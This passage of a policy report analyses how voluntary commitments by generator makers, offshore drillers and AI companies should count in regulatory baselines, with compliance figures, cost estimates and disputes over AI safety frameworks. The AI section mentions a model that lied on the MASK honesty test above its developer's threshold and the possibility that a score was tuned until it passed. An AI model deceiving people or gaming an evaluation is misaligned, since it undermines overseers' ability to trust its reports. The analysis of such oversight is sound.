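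CPSC's staff and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory, recreated 511 deaths in a computer model of how air and gases move through buildings. They ran about 140,000 simulations, covering 37 house designs, three detached garages and 28 kinds of weather. They estimated what would have happened if the generators had met each standard.

Almost everyone survived with UL 2201. With G300, deaths fell by 87 per cent to about 69, another 54 people needed hospital care, and 88 were treated and sent home.

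The simulations assumed that the shut-off worked as designed, and CPSC had reasons to think that 87 per cent overstated G300's effectiveness. Testers ran two generators that met G300 in an attached garage with its main door open. Too little carbon monoxide collected around the sensors to stop the engines, but enough entered the house to have injured anyone inside. One generator ran for almost five and a half hours before it ran out of fuel. The simulations also underrepresented outdoor generators, whose shut-offs are least likely to trigger. They accounted for less than 2 per cent of the simulated deaths but 6 per cent of the recorded ones. In one real incident, a generator that met G300 killed three people while running outside near a home.

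CPSC concluded that G300 did not adequately reduce the risk. The Act doesn't define "adequately", and 87 per cent is a large reduction for a safety device. But G300 looked inadequate compared with the emission limit in UL 2201, which showed that manufacturers could prevent most of the remaining deaths too.

UL 2201 also failed, despite its near-perfect result in the model. It does not require the shut-off to resist tampering, check itself for faults or survive dust and vibration, so CPSC did not expect it to perform as well in people's homes.

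### How many generators comply

In 2021 and 2022 the staff surveyed large manufacturers and checked models on sale. Three manufacturers said most or all of their models met G300, and one of them also met UL 2201. Four others said in 2021 they expected their compliance to rise substantially within a year. Only one of those four answered the 2022 survey, and it had missed its target. Most models from smaller foreign manufacturers met neither standard.

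The staff estimated that 30 per cent of generators sold in 2022 met G300's shut-off requirements. Five per cent of all generators sold met both those requirements and the UL 2201 emission limit. CPSC had already described compliance as minimal when the staff first reported on the standards in February 2022.

PGMA gave a much higher figure, telling CPSC in February 2023 that over 68 per cent of the generators its members shipped met the G300 shut-off requirement at the end of 2022. CPSC replied that this covered only PGMA's members, which are a small fraction of the 110 manufacturers but account for a substantial share of sales. Both figures could be right. If members sold about 44 per cent of all generators and nobody else complied, 68 per cent of members' shipments would be 30 per cent of the market. If members sold 70 per cent, the share that CPSC attributes to the ten largest firms, it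 would be about 48 per cent.

CPSC said that compliance with G300 would not be substantial even if it was somewhat above 30 per cent, but it did not say what figure would be enough. It also argued that deaths had not fallen since 2018, but this is weak evidence about compliance because generators last about 11 years. Americans bought 2.1 million in 2021, when they already owned more than 21 million. Even if every new generator had complied since 2018, most of those in use in 2022 would have been older. CPSC's complete data on deaths also ended in 2019, a year after the standards appeared.

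### From compliance rates to a baseline

The staff used the same estimates for the baseline. They assumed that without a rule, 30 per cent of new generators would meet the G300 shut-off requirements and 5 per cent would also meet the UL 2201 emission limit, every year for 30 years. The share of generators in use that met neither standard would still fall, from 91 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2053, as owners replaced old machines. Under these assumptions, CPSC expected more than 2,600 deaths over the 30 years.

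CPSC estimated that the rule would prevent 2,148 deaths and about 126,000 injuries. At a 3 per cent discount rate, it put the annual benefits at $1,046 million and the annual costs at $149 million, or about $39 per generator. The costs included redesigning models, adding sensors and cleaner engines, and replacing worn-out sensors.

Because PGMA disputed the 30 per cent, CPSC repeated the calculation with higher compliance in the baseline.

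| New generators with a G300 shut-off without the rule | Annual benefits | Annual costs | Net benefits | Benefits per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent (main estimate) | $1,046m | $149m | $897m | $7.02 |
| 60 per cent | $678m | $132m | $546m | $5.13 |
| 80 per cent | $433m | $122m | $311m | $3.56 |

Benefits fall by 59 per cent between the top and bottom rows, but costs fall by only 18 per cent, because the shut-off is the cheaper part of the rule and prevents most of the deaths. Benefits still exceed costs because G300 has no emission limit. If the figures continue in a straight line, the rule would bring net benefits of roughly $75 million a year even with a G300 shut-off on every generator. Extending the line the other way suggests that counting voluntary compliance lowered CPSC's main estimate of benefits by about a quarter.

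Compliance with the emission limit in UL 2201 mattered much less to this part of the analysis. When CPSC varied its assumed compliance rate from 5 per cent to 1 or 10 per cent, estimated net benefits changed by less than $5 million a year.

Holding compliance constant for 30 years probably made the rule look better than it was. Manufacturers had reached 30 per cent compliance within about four years of the standards' publication, and some planned to go further. The higher rates in the table allow for such increases. CPSC did not test the possibility that manufacturers would drop the shut-off once they no longer expected a rule, in which case the rule would be worth more than the main estimate.

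### Objections and delay

PGMA and three large manufacturers, Generac, Briggs & Stratton and Champion, had opposed the 2016 proposal. PGMA, Generac and Briggs & Stratton said that G300, which PGMA was then revising, would address nearly all deaths from generators in enclosed spaces. CPSC cited the 69 simulated deaths in response. PGMA and Briggs & Stratton also argued that a warning label, mandatory since 2007, had already lowered the death rate, but CPSC found no consistent fall in the rate.

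Manufacturers also disputed CPSC's authority. The Act bars it from regulating a risk that another agency could sufficiently reduce under certain other laws, and they said that EPA could limit generator emissions under the Clean Air Act. CPSC replied that EPA's powers concern outdoor air pollution, not people poisoned in their homes. The question came up again after the new proposal, when the House Oversight Committee's *CPSC Portable Generator Rule Oversight Letter* (2023) asked the agency for its analyses of jurisdiction, cost and safety. Power Progress' *Portable gen-set makers concerned about proposed CO rulemaking* (2024) reported that manufacturers were still objecting a year after the proposal.

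CPSC's commissioners had voted 4 to 0 to publish the 2023 proposal, and in its 2024 agenda CPSC was considering action on it within a year, but it did not act in that time. In September 2025 CPSC (2025) withdrew several old proposals, but not the one on generators. Its November 2025 *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* lists generators at the final rule stage. According to the statement, staff were assessing whether to adopt the UL and PGMA standards and planned to send the commissioners a notice in May 2026 that would release the data behind the proposal. Mondaq reported that the agency's operating plan for fiscal 2026 named only three new product standards, including one for generators, although the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) read the plan as a sign that enforcement would come first.

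CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* lists nothing on generators between late June and early August 2026. So the proposal still appeared to be pending in early August, almost twenty years after CPSC began the rulemaking in December 2006.

The estimates of 87 per cent effectiveness and 30 per cent compliance both concern the 2018 editions of UL 2201 and G300, but the standards have since changed. In its 2026 hurricane season advice, CPSC points buyers to models certified to the 2023 editions. Before it could rely on or reject the newer editions, CPSC would need new evidence on how well they work and how many generators meet them.

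### A yes-or-no test and a baseline

The staff assessed the two conditions separately. The simulations assumed that every generator met the standard and estimated how many people would survive, while the surveys and market research measured how many generators met it. Because CPSC may regulate if either condition fails, good results on one could not make up for poor results on the other. Nearly everyone survived in the simulations of UL 2201, but with 5 per cent of the market complying, CPSC could not have relied on it even if its shut-off rules had been complete.

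A baseline combines the share of generators that meet each standard with the share of deaths that standard prevents. If 25 per cent of new generators have only the G300 shut-off, which prevents about 87 per cent of deaths, and another 5 per cent meet UL 2201, which prevents almost all of them, the voluntary standards prevent roughly 27 per cent of the deaths that new generators would otherwise cause. The baseline can include that 27 per cent as partial credit, whereas under the Act the same evidence leads only to the conclusion that CPSC may regulate.

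The two approaches can also lead to opposite conclusions. If CPSC had accepted 87 per cent as an adequate reduction and counted compliance with G300 by 80 per cent of generators as substantial, the Act would have forbidden a rule that CPSC valued at $311 million a year in net benefits. The Act can also allow a rule whose estimated benefits are lower than its costs. In its 2025 agenda, CPSC found that the voluntary standards for batteries in electric scooters and similar vehicles fall short and that companies do not substantially comply with them. But it estimated that a rule would bring $100 million a year in benefits, with an upper bound of $580 million, against $155 million in costs.

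Companies have more to gain from disputing the evidence under the statutory test than in the benefit estimates. In those estimates, the rule passes easily whether 30 or 68 per cent of generators have a shut-off. Under the statutory test, a high enough percentage, together with a finding that G300 adequately reduces the risk, would block the rule.

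## Offshore drilling: voluntary safety management and a rare catastrophe

CPSC could simulate how many lives a generator's shut-off would save. The offshore oil and gas regulator had no comparable estimate for the voluntary measure it relied on from 1994 to 2010, because that measure was a set of management procedures. Companies that adopted it agreed to analyse hazards, control changes to equipment and staff, write down operating procedures and audit themselves. Like AI developers' safety frameworks, it committed companies to following processes rather than to achieving a level of risk.

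### How a proposed rule became a voluntary practice

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Interior Department, inspected oil and gas platforms in federal waters. In 1989 it asked the Marine Board, an expert panel, to review those inspections. The panel found that an operator could comply with the regulations without being safe. An MMS task force then recommended requiring every operator to have an approved safety management programme, and the agency published the idea in July 1991.

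Many commenters asked the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to delay rulemaking while the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, wrote a voluntary standard. API published that standard, Recommended Practice 75, which MMS had helped draft, in May 1993. MMS then postponed rulemaking for two years in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (1994) to see how many operators would adopt the practice. If too few did, MMS could require a safety management programme of all operators, or only of those with poor records.

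To track adoption, MMS worked with the trade associations to survey all operators at the end of 1994, 1995 and 1996, interviewed twenty companies, and had its inspectors ask about the programmes on routine visits. After two years it had found that companies had made progress in developing programmes but had too little evidence that crews were using them, so it extended the trial by a year. MMS's *Safety and Environmental Management Program (SEMP) on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (1997) announced that the programme would stay voluntary as long as the agency saw "satisfactory implementation efforts" across the industry. The notice set no percentage for "satisfactory". It claimed strong evidence that such programmes could improve safety, but gave no accident figures.

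The first edition of Recommended Practice 75 also did not cover drilling rigs, according to the national commission on the 2010 oil spill, as quoted in *API is compromised says Deepwater report* by Oil Change International, a campaign group. API revised the practice in 1998 to deal more fully with contractors, including those on mobile drilling units. Until then, operators could have followed it fully while leaving out some of their most dangerous work.

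### Why the mandate stalled

MMS raised the idea of a rule again in 2006, and its *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas* (2009) proposed to require four elements: hazards analysis, management of change, operating procedures and mechanical integrity. Most commenters wanted the programme to stay voluntary. They said the industry's safety record was excellent and a compulsory programme would prevent no more accidents than a voluntary one. Many also pointed out that MMS had judged the voluntary programme to be performing well as recently as 2003.

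API and two other industry groups objected that companies with working programmes would have to rewrite them to fit the rule. According to *Organizational responses of transnational private regulators after major accidents*, strong opposition from API defeated the regulator's attempts between 1991 and 2009 to introduce a mandate. Each year without a disaster helped the opponents, because it seemed to confirm that the voluntary practice was enough.

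On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out while the rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing it for BP. The explosion killed eleven people, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up that May, put the economic losses at tens of billions of dollars.

Six months after the blowout, the regulator, by then called the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), made all of Recommended Practice 75 compulsory. Its rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), gave operators a year to comply.

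### How many operators already had a programme

BOEMRE responded to the argument for a voluntary programme by citing figures on uptake. In 1998, operators responsible for 98 per cent of production said they had a programme. By 2006 the figure was about 60 per cent, and in 2009 only 54 per cent of operators had one.

The last figure measures something different from the first because it counts companies, regardless of how much they produce. It also includes partial programmes, which covered six of the practice's thirteen elements. The table separates them.

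| Size of operator | Complete programme | Partial programme | No known programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High activity | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Moderate activity | 19 | 10 | 12 | 41 |
| Low activity | 16 | 12 | 48 | 76 |
| All | 48 | 22 | 60 | 130 |

Only 37 per cent of operators had a complete programme, but these included all the largest operators. Operators in BOEMRE's low-activity class each produced less than a million barrels a year, and those in its moderate class less than ten million. Given those limits, the sixty operators without a programme together produced at most 168 million barrels a year, while the largest operator alone produced more than 300 million. Operators with a complete or partial programme therefore accounted for at least 64 per cent of production, and probably much more.

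The evidence of adherence was also weak. BOEMRE inferred who had a programme mainly from a voluntary form on which operators reported injuries, spills and hours worked. It thought the true number of operators with programmes was higher, because a company could run a good programme without sending in the form. But a company that did send it in could still have a poor programme.

### What the 2010 analysis counted

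BOEMRE estimated that the rule would cost $14.5 million to introduce and $78.4 million a year after that. It assumed no start-up cost for operators that already had a complete programme. A moderate-sized operator with a partial programme would pay $124,000 to complete it, compared with $375,000 for one starting from nothing. BOEMRE therefore counted the voluntary programmes as part of the baseline.

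BOEMRE's annual cost estimate included spending that operators were already making voluntarily. It counted $36.7 million for maintaining the safety management programmes of all 130 operators, with $1.67 million for each of the thirteen largest. About $27 million of this, nearly three-quarters, was for the 48 operators that already had complete programmes. BOEMRE also assumed that what existing users spent on managing their programmes "should not change significantly", so most of that $27 million belongs in the baseline. The largest other item was $41.4 million for paperwork.

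BOEMRE could have defended the higher figure by arguing that operators were abandoning their programmes, so some of the maintenance would stop without a rule. The fall from 98 to 60 per cent might support that argument, but BOEMRE did not make it. Doing so would also have required BOEMRE to count any safety that would otherwise have been lost from those programmes as a benefit of the rule.

BOEMRE did not estimate the rule's benefits in lives, spills or dollars, which it said were difficult to quantify, and it credited no risk reduction to the voluntary programmes or to the rule. It studied 1,930 incidents from 2001 to 2009 and linked most of them to at least one of the four elements in the 2009 proposal. These links show what kinds of failure a programme might address. To estimate how many it would prevent, BOEMRE needed to compare operators that had programmes with similar ones that did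 not, but its economic analysis makes no such comparison. The comparison could also have tested MMS's 1997 prediction that companies that stayed out would have worse records than their peers.

Instead of an estimate, BOEMRE cited a 1987 blowout that tilted a platform and cost $274 million. At $78.4 million a year, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one accident of that size every three and a half years. If a disaster like Macondo costs a round $20 billion, the rule would only have to lower the annual chance of one by 0.4 percentage points to break even. Moving the $27 million into the baseline lowers the required reduction to about 0.26 points.

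These thresholds are low, but the rule would not obviously meet them by extending programmes to operators that lacked them. BP had overtaken Shell as the leading company in the Gulf, so it was almost certainly among the thirteen large operators that BOEMRE listed as having a programme. An analyst who took having a programme as proof of safety would have concluded that the rule could not have prevented the accident that prompted it. For the largest operators, any benefit had to come from making existing programmes work better, through compulsory audits and the threat of penalties.

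### What the Commission concluded about voluntary practice

The Commission concluded in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, that the offshore industry would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight. It considered self-policing a useful supplement to regulation but never a substitute. Industry officials had told it that API's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. If so, the voluntary practice was not stringent, however many companies adopted it.

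The Commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in U.S. waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators to show how they would control their hazards. The comparison suggests that regulation matters, but it cannot show how much, because the work and the reporting of accidents may also differ. Most of the deaths compared did not involve blowouts.

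API responded in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (2011) that the industry had developed more than 235 exploration and production standards, and that government regulations cited 80 of them. This is good evidence of effort and technical skill, but it does not address the complaint that the standards required too little.

The Commission also looked at voluntary programmes in other industries, including Responsible Care, which chemical companies launched in Canada in 1985, a year after the gas leak in Bhopal, India. The programme now operates in 53 countries. Members promise to keep improving their health, safety and environmental performance, and the American Chemistry Council can expel those that do not comply. The Commission cited research suggesting that expulsion mattered less than the pressure executives of leading firms put on their counterparts at industry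 meetings. It did not estimate how much the programme had reduced pollution or accidents.

That would be easier to measure for chemical plants than for offshore drilling, because chemical plants are numerous and many release some pollution every year. A researcher could follow members and non-members over time. The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to join. The programme will look less effective than it is if the worst polluters join to repair their reputations, and more effective if the most careful companies join.

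The nuclear industry offers the strongest case for self-policing. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, U.S. utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends a team of about twenty people to inspect each site every two years. It grades the site from one to five and shares the grades with all the utilities' chief executives in a private meeting. The industry's insurer charges lower premiums to sites with good grades. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects the plants, so it is unclear what the institute would achieve alone. Its grades would give an analyst a regular outside judgement of how well each company keeps its promises, which MMS's surveys did not, but the institute keeps them confidential.

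### What a record without disasters can show

Before the blowout, BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, and its offshore safety record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. But after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed fifteen workers in 2005, federal investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls, and had neglected the risk of a major accident. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that personal safety is a poor guide to the risk of a major accident because larger accidents mostly arise from causes that occupational safety programmes do not target.

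A review of the management system itself also gave no clear warning. In March 2010, weeks before the blowout, reviewers surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon for Transocean, the rig's owner. They found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", but 46 per cent of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

Years without a disaster are weak evidence that safety programmes work when disasters would be rare anyway. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic blowout is 5 per cent a year without the programmes, and that they might halve it to 2.5 per cent. Nearly seventeen years passed between the publication of Recommended Practice 75 and the Macondo blowout. The chance of seventeen years without a blowout is 42 per cent if the programmes do nothing and 65 per cent if they halve the risk. An analyst who initially thought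 the two possibilities equally likely should then put the chance that the programmes work at only about 61 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take more than a century without a blowout.

By the same arithmetic, a blowout in the eighteenth year would lower the analyst's estimate only from 61 to about 44 per cent. Macondo alone therefore does not show that the voluntary programmes achieved nothing, just as the quiet years did not prove that they worked.

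Smaller accidents are more frequent and so more informative. The Commission lists 79 cases between 1996 and 2009 in which operators in the Gulf lost control of a well, 43 in the first seven years and 36 in the last seven. If the programmes prevented such accidents, and if uptake fell as BOEMRE believed, the number should have risen. But the list does not adjust for how many wells companies drilled, or show whether the operators involved had a programme. With this information, the regulator could have estimated the programmes' effect on loss of well control, though it would still have had to assume that whatever prevents small losses of control also prevents catastrophic ones.

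For the baseline, BOEMRE could count uptake of the voluntary programmes reasonably well and use it to estimate costs. The agency had to use judgement to estimate how much the programmes reduced risk, and it could have shown how the result changed if they prevented, for example, none, a quarter or half of major accidents. Better evidence of whether operators followed their programmes would have narrowed that range. In 2013, according to the National Academies, a second rule added a requirement that accredited outside auditors examine every operator's programme. These audits can reveal a programme that exists only on paper, which the voluntary surveys had struggled to detect.

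## Joint pledges by AI companies and how far they were kept

AI companies have made three joint pledges that an analyst could try to count in a baseline: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. The companies mostly promised procedures, such as testing and audits, so the analyst faces the same difficulty as the offshore drilling regulator, which could count who had adopted its voluntary practice but could not measure how much risk the practice removed.

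### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. They would have experts try to make their models misbehave before release (red-teaming) and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would guard their model weights, the numbers in a trained model that a thief could copy and run, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

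The companies promised to start immediately, but nobody set up a way to monitor them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call the lack of monitoring a key design flaw. The July promises applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could have kept releasing models that the promises didn't cover. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

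The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. This suits a no-rule baseline, because the promises as written last exactly as long as there is no rule. They also remained in place after the administration that obtained them left office, since the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI did not cancel them. But a company can stop keeping a promise without formally withdrawing it.

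### What the companies disclosed

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items, each quoted from the text, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had met the item. The team searched for documents published up to December 31, 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

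The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. The average scores for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 55% |
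| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Applying AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top figure overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and earned points by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. Security of model weights has the lowest score whichever of the paper's two figures is used, 17 per cent in its abstract or 22.9 per cent in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in one place and full marks in another.

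The overall average is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because it gives the same weight to supporting student training as to testing whether models help with biological weapons. Of the sixteen companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list, which included biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the U.S. government. These two items are the closest to what a frontier AI rule would require.

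These scores measure disclosure. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without publicizing it. That is especially likely for security, where publishing details might help a thief. A point means that a company published a description that fitted the promise, which may reveal little about what happens inside the company. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also rejected some companies' claims. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for reporting flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems.

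An analyst therefore cannot treat 53 per cent as the rate of adherence, or even as the lower limit of that rate. CPSC's 30 per cent figure for portable generators was also uncertain, but it described products that CPSC staff could buy and test.

The study does not show how much the pledge changed what companies did. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a model. This gap matters less for a baseline, because a practice that helps a company sell its product will probably continue whatever happens to the pledge. Testing that delays a release is much more likely to be dropped.

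### The Seoul commitments and the missing frameworks

In the next joint pledge, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies went further and promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the following AI summit, in France. The deadline was February 10, 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

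Each company had to state in its framework the threshold above which it would consider a risk intolerable. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the international law firm Freshfields, notes that the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if their safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold. As written, this is far stricter than anything in the 2023 pledge. But each company set its own threshold, and all of them reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they publicly explained why.

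The companies were to be open about how they carried out the pledge, and outsiders checked whether they kept it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of published policies. The March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows which companies had published soon after the deadline, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives the status that December.

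| What the sixteen original signatories did | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft, then a full framework in August 2025 | xAI |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

In its latest full count, in December 2025, METR found twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original signatories, and the other two from Nvidia and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Four more companies had joined the pledge by then. One of them, the Chinese developer 01.AI, had no framework in March 2025.

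Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the pledge to keep, but six of the sixteen companies had not done so after nineteen months. Compliance was weaker than with the braking commitment, which every signatory fulfilled within about a year of the deadline, even though writing a policy costs far less than fitting hardware to millions of cars. Some of the six may have concluded that they did not build frontier models and so did not need a framework. Even so, an analyst who counted every signatory as compliant would have overstated adherence from the start.

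Counting frameworks also overstates how far the pledges were kept, because the frameworks' contents differ. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six contained both: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul pledge covered both development and deployment, so by this measure six of the sixteen original signatories had put its central promise in writing. This count predates February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Cohere's framework deals largely with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, so it would add little to the baseline for a rule aimed at mass-casualty risks.

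The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the frameworks on its Seoul Commitment Tracker. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group concluded that companies had fallen short but credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity and models that deceive their developers.

### Disputes over Google and xAI

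It is harder to establish whether a company follows its published framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputed cases documented by the Midas Project, along with the companies' replies. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter oversight, so the replies matter as much as the accusations.

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when a model gains "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations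 applied. Google later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that the public therefore used a frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. This is plausible, but Gallagher offers no direct proof. Google may also have technically complied with its framework, if the further evaluations were thorough and took place before the launch. Because Google gave no details of those evaluations, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke a promise to test or only disclosed too little about the tests.

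xAI's case is easier to judge because its threshold was a number. Its draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months after the Seoul deadline. That version barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when someone puts pressure on it. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent.

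xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. There is something to this, since a test built around conversation may say little about a tool that edits software. However, Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater for models that act on their own, as coding models increasingly do. And if xAI had meant to exempt coding models, it could have done so in the framework a week earlier.

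xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, whose score was 49 per cent. The model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have worked on the score until it passed. A result one point inside a limit that the company chose and measured itself cannot settle which.

The two disputes are evidence about adherence, but they don't show how often companies kept their pledges. They came to light because the companies released models to the public and published scores. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other releases followed the frameworks, or how many breaches left no public evidence. According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, also found that outside checks on compliance remained limited and that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain.

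The disputes show that a company can narrow a promise without withdrawing it. Google treated an upgrade as the old model, and xAI treated a new model as a kind its pledge did not cover. NHTSA did not have this problem with automatic braking, because nobody could argue about whether a car had the equipment.

### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is listed among the Seoul signatories as xAI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legal requirement.

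The one-page document sets out four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that these controls worked. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

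The main advance on the earlier pledges is the use of auditors, who could check whether a company does what its documents describe, which Wang and colleagues could not. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common auditor appointed by the government and no agreed method of testing. Each company hires its own auditor, whose findings go to the company's board. If the findings stay there, an agency writing a baseline would know that audits took place but not their results. The nuclear industry's institute similarly keeps its grades confidential.

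The accord had no deadlines until administration officials met the signatories on December 3 and set some, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date. An analyst working in December 2026 therefore has no record yet of whether the companies kept these pledges. The first useful evidence will be whether six auditors are at work in the new year.

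Breaking the accord could still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for deceptive practices, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company had materially misled investors. These risks give the accord a little more weight than a bare promise, but they apply mainly to companies that falsely claim to comply and probably do much less to stop a company from openly leaving.

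Two things make it harder to predict whether the accord will last. First, Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Some of what the companies do under the accord may be anticipatory compliance, which they might drop if the bill failed. Second, the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm thinks could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development, so a court could weaken the accord even if every signatory wanted to keep it.

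The government also runs a voluntary review of frontier models, which Trump ordered in June 2026. In August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials would not say whether they planned to publish the review's terms. Without the terms, an analyst cannot estimate how much risk the review removes, even with a full list of participating companies.

### Whose risk the pledges cover

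Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were original signatories of all three pledges. Microsoft and Amazon signed the first two but not the accord, and xAI joined from Seoul onwards. The accord says that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt its controls, but only six have agreed to do so.

Coverage depends on the signatories' share of the risk rather than their number, and most of the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments contribute little to that risk. Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so promises about model weights hardly apply to them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, scored 74 per cent on average in their study, and the other ten companies scored 41. If nearly all the catastrophic risk came from those six, the higher figure would be more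 relevant, though it would still measure only disclosure.

Market share could be a badly misleading substitute for the share of risk in AI, though analysts can find figures for it. NHTSA could use it safely because one carmaker's car without automatic braking is about as dangerous as another's. Suppose that AI companies with 90 per cent of the market have made a pledge and the rest have not. If risk follows market share, coverage is 0.9. If the companies outside the pledge carry five times as much risk per point of market share, coverage falls to 0.64, and at twenty times it falls to 0.31.

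One reason to expect a gap of this kind is that companies have less incentive to promise to take a test they think they would fail. Most generators from smaller foreign manufacturers met neither voluntary standard, and the offshore operators without a safety programme were mainly small. Zhipu and Mistral, which had no framework in December 2025, also release models whose weights anyone can download. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer with few paying customers could therefore account for a large share of the risk.

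Dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, and most of the companies that build those models have signed the joint pledges. For a risk that only the best models pose, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, the pledges might therefore cover more than the signers' market share suggests. But other developers will reach the same level, perhaps within a year or two, and the risk will then spread to companies that have promised less. A ten-year baseline has to include that later period.

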